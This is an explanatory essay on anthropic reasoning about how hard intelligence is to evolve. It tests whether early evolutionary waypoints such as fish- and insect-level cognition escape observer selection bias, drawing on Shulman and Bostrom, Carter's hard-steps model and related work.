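# Why earlier evolutionary waypoints may escape observer selection bias

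## What is observer selection bias, and what does the waypoint argument claim?

An observer selection effect is a bias that arises because evidence is available only where observers exist. An observer here is a being able to ask how it came to exist, which on Earth means a human. This bias makes it harder to judge how difficult it is for intelligence to evolve. Humans know of one case in which evolution produced human-level intelligence, but they were bound to find it, since a planet where intelligence never evolved has no observers. Some people argue that simpler minds are better evidence. Insects and fish had working brains hundreds of millions of years before any observer existed, so the bias may affect evidence from them less, or not at all. This is the waypoint argument, where a waypoint is a level of animal cognition below the human level, such as insect-level or fish-level, that evolution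 reached at a datable stage.

### From evolution to engineering

The debate grew out of an argument about computers. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that intelligence had appeared in two widely separated branches of the animal kingdom, the vertebrates and the molluscs. He reasoned that if natural selection had produced something by trial and error, without a plan, then designing something equally good could not be impossibly difficult for people who do plan. He compared this with flight. Birds, bats and insects were evidence that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and engineers surpassed them within a few decades of the first successes.

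The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution produced it, then humans can produce artificial intelligence (AI) of the same level before long, by which he meant within centuries. To answer the possible objection that evolution had needed "an enormous amount of luck", Chalmers added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise easier to accept, but the first now asserts that evolution produced human intelligence without extraordinary luck, and the existence of humans alone is poor support for that claim.

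In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom rewrote the evolutionary argument to isolate its doubtful step, the claim that if evolution produced human intelligence, then human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution to produce. The argument needs this step to conclude that engineers should not find the problem extremely difficult. The same step supports a more literal version of the argument, in which programmers breed intelligent software by running genetic algorithms (programs that vary and select candidate solutions) on very fast computers. If evolution needed many planets to have a good chance of producing intelligence, the programmers would have to simulate many planets too.

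### Two hypotheses and one observation

To test the step, Shulman and Bostrom described two ways the world might be.

- **Non-hard Intelligence.** A smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, because many simple and easily discovered algorithms for intelligence exist. On most planets with life, human-level intelligence develops too.
- **Hard Intelligence.** Workable algorithms are rare, and no smooth path leads to them. Evolution needs extraordinary luck, and only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever gets there. (The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms.)

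These hypotheses could hardly differ more, and yet every civilisation that evolves under either of them will look back and find that evolution managed to produce its ancestors. Probability theory gives an exact way to put this. The likelihood ratio of an observation is the number of times more probable it is under one hypothesis than under another, and Bayes' rule multiplies one's prior odds by that number:

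odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

An observer is certain to find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether Hard Intelligence or Non-hard Intelligence is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so someone who gave Hard Intelligence a 30 per cent chance before reflecting on human existence should still give it 30 per cent afterwards.

If a probe landed on a randomly chosen life-bearing planet and found a civilisation, the discovery would all but rule out Hard Intelligence. Its probability would be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ under Hard Intelligence, but more than one half under Non-hard Intelligence. The naive evolutionary argument in effect treats humans like the probe, but humans could not have found themselves on a planet where intelligence had not evolved.

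The objection removes one reason for thinking that intelligence evolves easily, but it does not show that intelligence is hard to evolve, and Shulman and Bostrom concluded that other evidence could wholly or moderately defuse it. The calculation also treats Earth as a random draw from planets that have observers, following a common rule called the Self-Sampling Assumption. Under the rival Self-Indication Assumption, one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers like oneself.

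### Why sonar is different

Selection effects of this kind do not undermine every inference from the evolutionary record. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a set of slides for a talk, Shulman compared the claim that sonar probably isn't ridiculously hard to evolve with the same claim about intelligence. He labelled the first "sensible" and the second "suspect", although a naive engineer might suppose that the two abilities are about equally difficult, since each appeared on Earth within some four billion years. We would not expect to find bats and dolphins using sonar if it were very hard to evolve, but we would still find ourselves using intelligence even if it were.

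Shulman and Bostrom illustrated the sonar case with numbers. Suppose someone considers two hypotheses equally likely: echolocation occurs on 1 per cent of planets with observers like us, or it occurs on all of them. She then learns that Earth has it. That observation is 100 times more probable under the second hypothesis, so her confidence in the second should rise from 50 per cent to 100/101, or about 99 per cent. But if the two hypotheses are that human-level intelligence arises on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with life, learning that Earth has it leaves her confidence at 50 per cent.

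Sonar escapes observer selection bias because humans could have evolved on a planet without it. A prerequisite is a development without which observers would not have evolved on a planet, so observers will find it in their past however improbable it was, just as they will find intelligence. According to Shulman and Bostrom, other innovations will be present only if they are relatively easy, given the background conditions. For sonar, those conditions include the ears, muscles and nervous system that bats already had, so its presence on Earth is evidence that sonar is easy to add to an animal of that sort, but not that the animal itself was easy to evolve.

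### The waypoint argument

An insect brain is plainly less than human intelligence, and plainly closer to it than sonar is. The waypoint argument treats insect-level and fish-level cognition as belonging on the sonar side of the line, or at least nearer to it. Its premises are these:

1. Observers will find that human-level intelligence evolved on their planet however hard it is to evolve, so its evolution on Earth is badly biased evidence about that difficulty.
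2. The presence of a trait on Earth is less biased evidence about how hard the trait is to evolve, the less the existence of observers guarantees that presence.
3. Insect-level and fish-level cognition arose hundreds of millions of years before any observer existed.
4. When a trait arose that long before observers did, their existence does not guarantee its presence, or guarantees it much less firmly than it guarantees human-level intelligence.
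5. Evolution on Earth did produce insect-level and fish-level cognition.

The waypoint argument's conclusion is that the evolution of insect-level and fish-level cognition on Earth is less biased evidence than the evolution of human intelligence, and that it supports the view that such cognition is not extremely hard to evolve.

Premise 1 is Shulman and Bostrom's objection, which the waypoint argument accepts. Premise 2 mostly defines "biased", and premises 3 and 5 are claims about natural history. The argument depends most on premise 4, which infers a claim about probabilities from a fact about dates and is by far the most doubtful of the five.

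The conclusion is only that the evidence is "less biased", not that it is unbiased, and it covers insects and fish, not people or machines. Applying it to engineering requires the same inference that Moravec's argument needed, from what is not too hard for natural selection to what is not too hard for designers, and Shulman and Bostrom insisted that this inference needs its own support. The conclusion could still interest engineers. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, likened the best computer-controlled robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates, and he expected a thousandfold increase in computer power to make reptile-like competence possible. For anyone who measures progress on a scale like that, evidence about the lower levels has some value even if the top level remains obscure.

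### Where the argument comes from

This five-premise argument is a reconstruction from sources written in different decades. The oldest material is Moravec's survey of animal minds, which goes back at least to *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, an essay dated May 1976 that opens with a section on the natural history of intelligence. Moravec did not discuss selection effects. In a 2010 online exchange, one side did consider them, and the other replied by pointing to ravens, octopuses, rats and dolphins, any of which would seem impressively clever if it were a computer program. The first side answered that these animals had not evolved completely independently of one another, and that nobody knew how far their abilities were from general intelligence.

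In his slides and his paper with Bostrom, Shulman replied that octopuses, crows and elephants are evidence that complex learning, memory and tool use can evolve from very simple beginnings. Chalmers, in his reply to the commentators on *The Singularity*, agreed that the parallel evolution of intelligence in octopuses is evidence "not undercut by observer effects", though he added that the issues are not clear-cut. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, summarises Shulman and Bostrom as holding that intelligence-related traits in octopuses, corvids and elephants "provide unbiased evidence". This overstates their claim, because they warned that an octopus brain may work in ways that do not scale up to human intelligence, and that selection effects could still conceal extraordinary luck in whatever these animals and humans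 have in common.

Shulman and Bostrom's argument also differs from the waypoint argument because it relies on repetition rather than age. Observers should expect each prerequisite to have evolved at least once among their ancestors, but being an observer doesn't require it to have evolved twice, or in another lineage. An octopus can satisfy both tests, so the two are easy to confuse. Early fish are a harder case because, unlike insects, they are on the ancestral line, the chain of ancestors leading to humans.

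### Dates of the waypoints

The dates below are approximate. Those for fish and insects are standard textbook figures.

- **First nervous systems:** less than a billion years ago, according to Shulman and Bostrom, and more than 560 million, since the most recent common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least that long ago and already had a very primitive one.
- **Early fish:** a little over 500 million years ago.
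- **Insects:** a little over 400 million years ago.
- **Mammals:** a little over 200 million years ago for the first true mammals. Shulman's slides give 280 million, a date that fits the forerunners of mammals better.
- **Apes:** 14 to 18 million years ago for the hominids, the family of great apes and humans, in Shulman's slides. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about 6 million years ago.
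- **Humans:** about a million years ago on Shulman's rounding, and roughly 300,000 for *Homo sapiens*.

Premise 3 is therefore safe for when the animals appeared, but a little less safe for when their cognition did. We can date bodies from fossils, but we have to infer what the animals could do from their living relatives. A honeybee has just under a million neurons and a fruit fly about a hundred thousand, and we have no good reason to assume that the earliest insects had a honeybee's abilities. But so much time separates these animals from the first observers that the premise would hold even if the dates were off by a hundred million years.

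### Three objections

The fact that a trait evolved long ago may not be evidence that it evolved easily. A hard step is a required evolutionary change whose expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. If fish-level cognition was such a step, observers would still find that it had evolved early enough for them to exist. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) points out that the physicist Brandon Carter, who devised the model, allowed that it applies equally to the last stage before humans and to less advanced stages of development.

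The waypoints may also have depended on a lucky step in still earlier animals. Fish, insects and octopuses all inherited nerve cells from a remote common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom listed nervous systems among the developments whose rarity a selection effect might hide. If observers need nerve cells, then the evolution of nerve cells could have been the only improbable step, and every later brain would look easy to evolve because that step had already happened.

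Finally, the argument may work only for insects and fish. Shulman thought the evidence left open, among other possibilities, a single hard step between the intelligence of chimpanzees, crows and octopuses and that of humans. No second species on Earth has independently reached human-level intelligence, so there is no repeated evolution to rule out such a step.

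## Does a waypoint escape the bias because it came before observers?

Premise 4 of the waypoint argument is that, because fish-level cognition evolved long ago, the existence of observers does not guarantee it, or guarantees it less firmly than it guarantees human intelligence.

Family history shows how an event can come before an observer and still be subject to selection bias. A woman who traces her family tree will find that her great-great-grandmother survived childhood. She can't conclude that few children died in those days, because she would have found the same thing even if nine in ten had died. Her great-great-grandmother's sisters lived at the same time, but her own birth did not depend on their survival. If the parish register shows that all four of them grew up too, she has some evidence that child mortality was low.

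### When observers needed the waypoint

Let W mean that a certain waypoint evolved on a planet, and O that observers evolved there. Let p be the chance of W on a planet that has life and whatever earlier developments the waypoint builds on. Anyone who studies Earth's past already knows O, so the question is whether P(W | O), the probability of W given O, changes with p.

If W is a prerequisite, observers evolve only on planets that have W, so P(O) = p × P(O | W). Bayes' rule then gives:

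P(W | O) = p × P(O | W) / P(O) = 1

The chance p appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out. Suppose that fish-level cognition evolves on one suitable planet in ten, or on one in ten billion. Under either hypothesis, observers who needed it are certain to find it in their past, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The calculation doesn't include a date, so the result doesn't depend on how long the waypoint preceded observers.

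The long gap between a waypoint and observers is a reason to think that P(O | W) is low, but premise 4 is about P(W | O). Much could have gone wrong in the half billion years after the early fish, and nothing about them ensured that some of their descendants would be observers. If only one planet in a hundred with fish-level cognition goes on to have observers, P(O | W) is 0.01, but P(W | O) is still 1 if fish-level cognition is a prerequisite for observers.

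A waypoint that came before observers may still be subject to the bias, because everything necessary for observers to exist also came before them. A trait that first evolved after observers existed would escape the bias, since it could not have been necessary for their existence.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) quotes an example of a very old fact that observers were still bound to find. It comes from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall's estimate of the lifespan of the human species. If humans could not have evolved without 10 million years free of asteroid impacts, they will find such a period in their past, however often asteroids usually strike. Thomas accepts this but disputes what others have inferred from similar cases. His objection also bears on waypoints.

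### Can existence itself be evidence?

Several authors had argued that the historical record is a poor guide to the frequency of natural catastrophes that could wipe out life, because nobody could have found a fatal one in their own past. Thomas replies that the long survival of life is evidence that such catastrophes are rare.

He illustrates the point with a woman called Sarah, who fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns little or nothing from the catch about how many smaller fish there are. But if she knows that someone carefully designed the net to catch all the fish in that pond, the size of the holes is strong evidence that the pond has no small fish. In both versions, the catch adds nothing once Sarah knows about the net, but she can learn more from the net in the second.

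For a waypoint, the existence of observers plays the part of the net and fish-level cognition the part of the catch. The probability of finding both facts is:

P(W and O) = P(O) × P(W | O)

When W is a prerequisite, P(W | O) is 1, so we can learn about p only from P(O), that is, from the existence of observers. Philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence counts as evidence in this way, but under either answer, early fish are no less biased as evidence than humans are, contrary to the waypoint argument. If our existence isn't evidence, early fish give us no information about how hard fish-level cognition is to evolve, just as humans give us none about human intelligence. If it is evidence, it favours an easy path to human intelligence as well as an easy path to fish.

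A related dispute concerns a prisoner who survives a firing squad. He could never have observed his own death, yet he may reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) defends inferences of this kind against the philosopher Elliott Sober, and argues that he is confused about which facts a person should treat as background. The prisoner was alive before the shots, so he can ask how likely he then was to survive them, whereas no human was alive before the first fish. Someone who exists because of an event may not be able to learn from its outcome in the way that someone who existed beforehand can. Premise 4 has this the wrong way round, since it treats the late arrival of observers as an advantage.

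### When observers could have done without it

If observers do not require W, and are equally common on suitable planets with and without it, then W and O are independent and P(W | O) is p. The likelihood ratio for two hypotheses is then the ratio of their values of p. Shulman and Bostrom got a ratio of 100 for echolocation this way, by comparing a hypothesis in which it evolves on 1 per cent of planets with one in which it evolves on 100 per cent. Shulman's slides use 90 per cent as the higher figure, which gives a ratio of 90.

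Shulman and Bostrom stated their percentages for planets with observers relevantly similar to us, so their 1 per cent is already a value of P(W | O), and they did not need to assume independence. That assumption is necessary for estimating how often echolocation evolves on suitable planets in general.

Finding an independent trait even once is strong evidence that it is not extremely hard to evolve. Someone who does not know even the order of magnitude of p might spread her confidence evenly over the twelve powers of ten between 10⁻¹² and 1. She starts with a 1 in 12 chance that p is above one tenth. If W is independent and she finds it on her own planet, she should weight each possible value of p by p itself, which raises that chance to 90 per cent. If W is a prerequisite, finding it does not change her confidence.

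This calculation assumes that she chose the trait before she looked. People chose insects as a benchmark after they knew insects existed, and nobody asks about the many kinds of animal mind that never evolved. That weakens the evidence against extreme difficulty, but the evidence remains strong unless the list of candidate traits is enormous. If there were a thousand candidates, each with an independent chance of one in ten billion, the chance of finding at least one would be about one in ten million.

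Many traits lie somewhere between echolocation and a strict prerequisite, because they make observers more likely without being necessary. Let r be the frequency of observers on suitable planets without W, divided by their frequency on suitable planets with it. Then:

P(W | O) = p / (p + (1 − p) × r)

When r is 0, W is a prerequisite and the formula gives 1. When r is 1, W and O are independent and it gives p. If the two hypotheses are again that W occurs on 1 per cent or 100 per cent of suitable planets, the likelihood ratio is 100 when r is 1, about 11 when r is 0.1, and about 2 when r is 0.01.

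*Discrimination-Conduciveness and Observation Selection Effects* gives a general account on which selection effects come in degrees in this way. It compares two processes of observation by how much a shift from one to the other changes how well the possible observations discriminate between hypotheses. A probe that landed on a random suitable planet and found W would have evidence with a ratio of 100. If r were one hundredth, observers who found W on their own planet would have evidence with a ratio of only about 2. This comparison gives "less biased" in premise 2 an exact meaning, on which the degree of bias depends on r, not on when W evolved.

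Finding W in our past can be evidence against extremely small values of p, even if W made observers much more likely to evolve. Suppose observers are a million times more common on planets with W than on planets without it. If p were one in ten thousand, 99 per cent of observers would still find W in their past, so finding it would hardly count against that hypothesis. But if p were one in a hundred million, only about 1 per cent of them would find it. Observers who find W therefore have good evidence that p is not far below one in a million. They would not have this evidence if W were strictly necessary for observers, because then all observers would find W however small p was.

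### No harder than human intelligence

One conclusion does hold for every prerequisite. Since each planet with observers must also have W, planets with W are at least as common as planets with observers:

P(W) ≥ P(O)

If observers needed fish-level cognition, it is therefore no harder to evolve than human intelligence. Shulman's slides contain a similar point about engineering, with evolution as an upper bound on difficulty. If we know that evolution can produce a feature, we know something about how difficult it can be.

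But P(O) may be tiny. Under Hard Intelligence, with observers on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inequality is compatible with fish-level cognition on only 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹. The inequality also follows from the definition of a prerequisite, so finding fish in the fossil record does not strengthen it.

It is tempting to reply that the earlier and simpler achievement must at least have been much the easier part. Suppose that the chance of observers on a suitable planet is 10⁻¹². The improbable part of the history could lie before the waypoint or after it, as in these two cases, which imagine 10²⁴ suitable planets:

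| | Luck mostly before the waypoint | Luck mostly after the waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the waypoint | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻² |
| Chance of observers once it exists | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Planets with the waypoint | 10¹⁴ | 10²² |
| Planets with observers | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| Observers who find the waypoint in their past | All | All |

Fish-level cognition is a hundred million times rarer in one case than in the other, and a probe sent to a random planet could probably tell the two cases apart if it found any fish. Observers who look only at their own past cannot use the fact that W occurred to tell which case they are in. The date of the waypoint is separate evidence and would have to distinguish the cases by itself. Counting one's own existence as evidence does not help either, because the number of planets with observers is the same in both cases.

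The two cases differ in how many planets have fish-level cognition but no observers. For every planet with observers, there are 99 such planets if the luck came early and almost ten billion if it came late. We would have to survey these planets to find out which case is ours, and we have never found one.

### Which waypoints did observers need?

A waypoint is a level of cognition, and the evolution of observers may have required that level without requiring the animals we name it after. Human ancestors presumably passed through something like insect-level cognition. If so, given that observers exist, this level was as certain to appear somewhere on Earth as human intelligence was, but it was not certain to appear in insects, because they are not human ancestors.

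This is why Shulman and Bostrom relied on repetition. Suppose that thirty lineages outside human ancestry each had an independent chance q of reaching insect-level cognition. If q is one tenth, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96 per cent. If q is one in ten billion, it is about 3 in a billion. Finding at least one success among these lineages would therefore favour the easier hypothesis by a factor of about 300 million, while the success of our own ancestors would not favour it at all. The size of that factor depends on the lineages being independent, which is a strong assumption about animals that share ancestors.

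Whether observers needed a waypoint also depends on who counts as an observer. Azhar and Linnemann (2025), in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, start from the anthropic principle that what we can expect to observe is limited by "the conditions necessary for our presence as observers". They object that "our presence as observers" can be interpreted in more than one way. If it refers to human beings with their actual ancestry, early fish were necessary. If it refers to any beings able to ask how they came to exist, then perhaps the descendants of some mollusc could have asked that on an Earth without fish. Those descendants would probably still have had ancestors with roughly the abilities of a fish, so the broader reading weakens the case that fish were necessary more than the case that fish-level cognition was.

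The table below sorts four waypoints by whether observers required them and whether they arose more than once. Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012 that nervous systems had evolved only once, but biologists now dispute this.

| Waypoint | Did observers require it? | Did it arise more than once? | Does its presence count against extreme difficulty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neurons | Almost certainly | Disputed | Only if there was a second origin |
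| Early fish | Yes, for humans | The fish themselves did not; octopuses may have reached a similar level separately | Not in the fish themselves |
| Insects | Not as ancestors, though perhaps in some indirect way | Perhaps, if insects and vertebrates reached this level separately | Yes, if they did |
| Octopuses | No known need for them | Apparently, since some vertebrates have similar abilities | Yes, given what octopuses and vertebrates both inherited |

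The waypoint argument is invalid when it relies on dates. It fails most clearly for early fish, which are older than insects but are among our ancestors. A better version replaces premise 4 with the claim that the existence of observers does not guarantee that a level of cognition arose in a lineage they did not need. This version is worth testing on insects and octopuses. It succeeds only if they evolved their abilities separately from our ancestors, and it could still mislead us if they and our ancestors all inherited the one thing that was hard to evolve.

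## Would an early step that needed great luck look any different in the record?

If observers needed an evolutionary step, a short wait for it is much weaker evidence that the step was easy than it seems. Early fish appeared a little over 500 million years ago, perhaps 100 million years after the first animals. We might expect fish-level cognition to have taken far longer if it had needed extraordinary luck, and if that inference were strong, the dates could still support part of the waypoint argument. Brandon Carter's hard-steps model lets us calculate how strong it is.

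### Carter's coincidence

Carter's 1983 argument began with the observation that humans appeared when Earth was about 5 billion years old, while the Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years in all. These times differ by only a factor of two, even though they seem to depend on unrelated processes. The Sun's lifetime depends on its supply of hydrogen, and the time needed to evolve an observer depends on mutation, selection and accident, so one could easily have been a thousand times longer than the other.

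In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright present Carter's reasoning as a choice between three possibilities for the average time evolution would take to produce observers on a planet like Earth if the planet stayed habitable for ever. If that time were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, observers should usually appear on a young planet, and Carter could think of no reason why humans should have been "greatly delayed". If it were about equal to the Sun's lifetime, two unrelated processes would happen to take about the same time, which he thought implausible.

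The remaining possibility was that evolution typically needs much longer than the Sun's lifetime to produce observers. On most planets, it would then fail to produce them before the star burned out. On the few planets where it succeeded, it would probably have used up a good part of the time available. Observers could exist only on those few planets, so they would find that evolution had taken roughly as long as their star's lifetime.

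Climate models have since shortened estimates of how long Earth will remain habitable. The Sun grows brighter as it ages, and Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, estimate that complex life has 0.8 to 1.3 billion years left. Mills and colleagues cite estimates of up to 1.9 billion. Humans therefore arrived roughly four fifths of the way through the habitable period, rather than halfway.

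### Why hard steps all take about the same time

Suppose observers require n hard steps in a fixed order, and Earth stays habitable for a time T. Once the previous step has happened, step i has a constant chance λᵢ of happening per unit of time. Its expected waiting time is 1/λᵢ, which is much longer than T because the step is hard.

The probability of a timetable in which the steps happen at times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ is the product of the rates, λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ, multiplied by the chance that no step happened earlier than the timetable requires. This chance is always close to 1, because a hard step is very unlikely to happen in any given stretch of the habitable period. The product of the rates doesn't depend on the times, so every timetable that fits into T is about equally probable.

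To get the total chance of success, we add up all these timetables. If the n times could fall anywhere, they would fill a space of size Tⁿ, but only one of the n! possible orders is the right one. Therefore:

P(all n steps by time T) ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × Tⁿ / n!

If two steps each have an expected waiting time of 10T, the chance of success is about 0.1 × 0.1 / 2, or 1 in 200.

Observers live only on planets where all the steps succeeded. On those planets, the timetable has the same distribution as n points placed at random along a line of length T and then sorted. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps. No gap has any reason to be longer than another, so each averages T/(n + 1), including the one after the last step. Step r therefore falls on average at:

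r × T / (n + 1)

The rates do not appear in this formula, so on planets where both steps succeed, a step with an expected waiting time of 100 billion years will take as long, on average, as one with an expected waiting time of 10¹⁰⁰ years.

The economist Robin Hanson explained this result with a set of locks in *The Great Filter* (1998). A person has one hour to open five combination locks, one after another, by trial and error. The first lock has one dial with ten numbers, and each later lock has one more dial, so it takes ten times as long as the one before. Hanson then looked only at the rare cases in which the person opened all five within the hour.

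| Lock | Expected time with no deadline (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 |

The easy locks take about their usual time. The two hardest take about 14 minutes each, although one is ten times harder than the other, and another 14 minutes remain at the end. *Five Locks*, a web page with a similar puzzle and a half-hour limit, reports a simulation of 200 million attempts. Only 162,767 succeeded, and in those the last two locks averaged 457 and 460 seconds.

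The same reasoning applies to the two histories of fish-level cognition in the previous section, one with most of the luck before the waypoint and the other with most of it after. If each stage was a single hard step, both histories lead to the same distribution of dates, so we can't tell from the waypoint's date which history is ours. In both, on planets with observers, the waypoint falls on average a third of the way through the habitable period, and observers appear on average two thirds of the way through.

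### How much does a quick start prove?

The origin of life is the usual example of an early step. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, argued that a selection effect could produce its early date even if life were hard to start, because on a planet with observers, the first hard step has to leave time for all the others. Many people find this hard to believe. In an excerpt from a draft, Hanson (1996) raised the objection himself, asking why a step that should take trillions of years happened on Earth within a few hundred million. Charles Lineweaver, in Inference's *A Lonely Universe*, gives the familiar reasoning that because life appeared early on Earth, it should be common in the universe.

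A quick start is still some evidence of ease, and we can estimate how much. Suppose that a step took a time d, and that it was one of n steps that might have been hard. If it was hard, the probability density of so short a wait is about n/T. If it was easy, the density depends on how easy, and the hypothesis that fits best is that such steps take d on average. The density is then 1/(e × d), where e is about 2.72. The likelihood ratio in favour of ease is therefore at most about:

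T / (n × e × d)

Life seems to have appeared about 400 million years after Earth became habitable. If T is 5.5 billion years and n is 6, that wait gives a ratio of about 0.8, which hardly favours either view. A wait of 100 million years, like the one between the first animals and early fish, gives a ratio of about 3. Both figures overstate the support for the hypothesis of ease, because its rate is chosen after the date is known.

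Much shorter waits would be better evidence. A wait of 5 million years gives a ratio of nearly 70. Using a more elaborate method, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues similarly found that evidence of life within 5 million years of the start of habitability would show that life's origin was not extremely improbable. Complex cells dating from 3 billion years ago, more than a billion years before the usual date, would not rule out an expected wait of over a trillion years.

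Even if life appeared very quickly on Earth, that might not show whether the first step needed great luck, because life could have begun elsewhere. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, took up a suggestion by the physicist Paul Davies that life began on Mars, where conditions may have been favourable earlier, and reached Earth on meteorites. The first step could then have taken several hundred million years and still have seemed almost immediate on Earth.

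The dates of waypoints are therefore only weak evidence of how easily they evolved. A likelihood ratio of 3 would raise confidence that fish-level cognition was easy to evolve, given the first animals, from 50 to 75 per cent. It would do very little to persuade someone who started with strong doubts. It also leaves open whether the first animals were hard to evolve.

### How many hard steps could there have been?

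The time remaining is better evidence about the number of hard steps than about their difficulty. Suppose Earth stays habitable for 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion of them remain. All the hard steps then fell within the first 80 per cent of the period. The chance that n random points would all fall there is 0.8ⁿ. For seven steps that is about 21 per cent, so seven is plausible.

To compare different numbers of hard steps, n, we need the probability that the last step fell at about the 80 per cent mark, rather than at any time before it. This probability is proportional to n × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹. The last column of the table below shows it on a scale where a single hard step has the value 1.

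| Number of hard steps | Chance that at least 1.1 billion years remain | Support from the time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 41% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 33% | 2.0 |
| 7 | 21% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 11% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.3 |

Four or five hard steps fit best, but the evidence favours them over one step by only two to one. Twenty steps would fit poorly, because observers would then usually arrive much nearer the end of the time available. Under the older estimate of 5 billion years remaining, three or more steps seemed too many, so Carter at first proposed only one or two.

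The limit on the number of hard steps also limits how many are likely to have occurred during animal evolution. Suppose there were seven and the last was human intelligence. The other six could have occurred at any time in the preceding 4.4 billion years, so on average fewer than one would fall in the 600 million years since the first animals. The chance of three or more in that period is about 4 per cent. The model therefore allows one or two steps that needed great luck between the first animals and humans, but it is hard to reconcile with separate lucky steps for neurons, fish-level cognition, mammals and apes.

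But none of this limits how hard a step could have been. Two hard steps could make observers rarer than ten would, if the two had much longer expected waiting times.

One extension of the model weakens the conclusion about the last 600 million years. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) added catastrophes that can undo a step. If catastrophes harm complex life more than simple life, hard steps tend to come faster towards the present, because on planets that succeed, evolution has usually got through its most fragile stages before a catastrophe could reverse them. The growth in complexity over the last 500 million years could then include unrecognised hard steps. An early fish brain might be one, even though it followed soon after the first animals.

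### Which steps were the hard ones?

Carter is one of several researchers who have tried to match the model to events in Earth's history. He started from the time remaining, which suggested between four and eight hard steps. He then looked for major transitions at roughly equal intervals, using a list by the palaeontologist William Schopf, and found gaps of 0.6 to 1.3 billion years, averaging about 0.8 billion. He concluded that six steps fit best if life began on Mars, and five if it began on Earth, because its origin would then have been too quick to count as a hard step.

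Watson (2008), in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, worked out the probability distribution for the date of each step. His best guess was four steps, and he put the number below ten. He also considered matching the hard steps to major changes in the chemical cycles that connect life with the oceans and atmosphere. Hanson put more weight on the shorter intervals in the later fossil record, which suggested a typical gap of about 0.3 billion years and seven to nine steps in total.

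| Source | Estimated number | Candidate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 7 to 9 | Life, complex cells, sex, widespread many-celled life, the egg that let vertebrates breed on land, and perhaps language; some of these may include several steps |
| Carter | 5 or 6 | Life, photosynthesising bacteria, complex cells, sex, large animals, human civilisation |
| Watson | 4, and fewer than 10 | Candidates include the genetic code, complex cells, sex and specialised cells in many-celled bodies, according to Nautilus |
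| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Up to 4, chosen in advance | Life, complex cells, sex, human intelligence |

As the table shows, Carter counted the first animals as a hard step, while Snyder-Beattie and colleagues left them out. They pointed out that multicellular life is thought to have evolved independently more than 40 times, so it can't be astronomically improbable. Carter could reply that most of those lineages are nothing like animals.

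Carter, Hanson, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues didn't list nervous systems, insects or fish. That isn't evidence that these steps were easy, because the researchers were looking for a few large changes at wide intervals, and anything that happened soon after the first animals was likely to be left out.

### Can the dates tell us how hard the steps were?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reversed Carter's method, which assumed that the steps were hard and estimated their number. They fixed the number and used the dates to estimate the expected time for each step. They spread their initial confidence evenly over the powers of ten from 10⁻¹⁴ billion years, about the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide, to 10¹⁰ billion years.

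They then calculated how probable the actual dates were for each set of expected times. To correct for observer selection, they divided that probability by the chance that all the steps would happen while Earth was habitable. Without the correction, very long expected times would seem almost impossible, since the steps did happen. The corrected probability levels off above zero as the expected times increase.

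In their main four-step calculation, life became possible 4.2 billion years ago and appeared 3.8 billion years ago. Complex cells followed 1.8 billion years ago, sex 1.2 billion years ago, and human intelligence at about the present. Before accounting for these dates, they were 18 per cent confident that a planet like Earth had more than a 1 per cent chance of completing all four steps. Afterwards, their confidence fell to 0.03 per cent.

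Most of this apparently strong evidence that the steps were extremely hard comes from the starting assumptions, which allowed expected times spanning 24 powers of ten. The dates make expected times far below 100 million years very improbable, which removes about 13 of those powers. Fewer than two of the remaining 11 cover times shorter than Earth's habitable lifetime, so most of the remaining probability falls on steps that would usually take longer than that.

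The authors acknowledged that the dates fit long expected times and extremely long ones equally well, so only the starting assumptions can decide between them. They calculated that reversing the result with three steps would require ruling out expected times above about 40 billion years, just to have 10 per cent confidence that a planet like Earth had more than a 10 per cent chance of producing observers. They thought it unreasonable to rule out so much when the biology is so uncertain. Someone who believed that a smooth evolutionary path led to each step might well disagree, and the dates would not refute that view.

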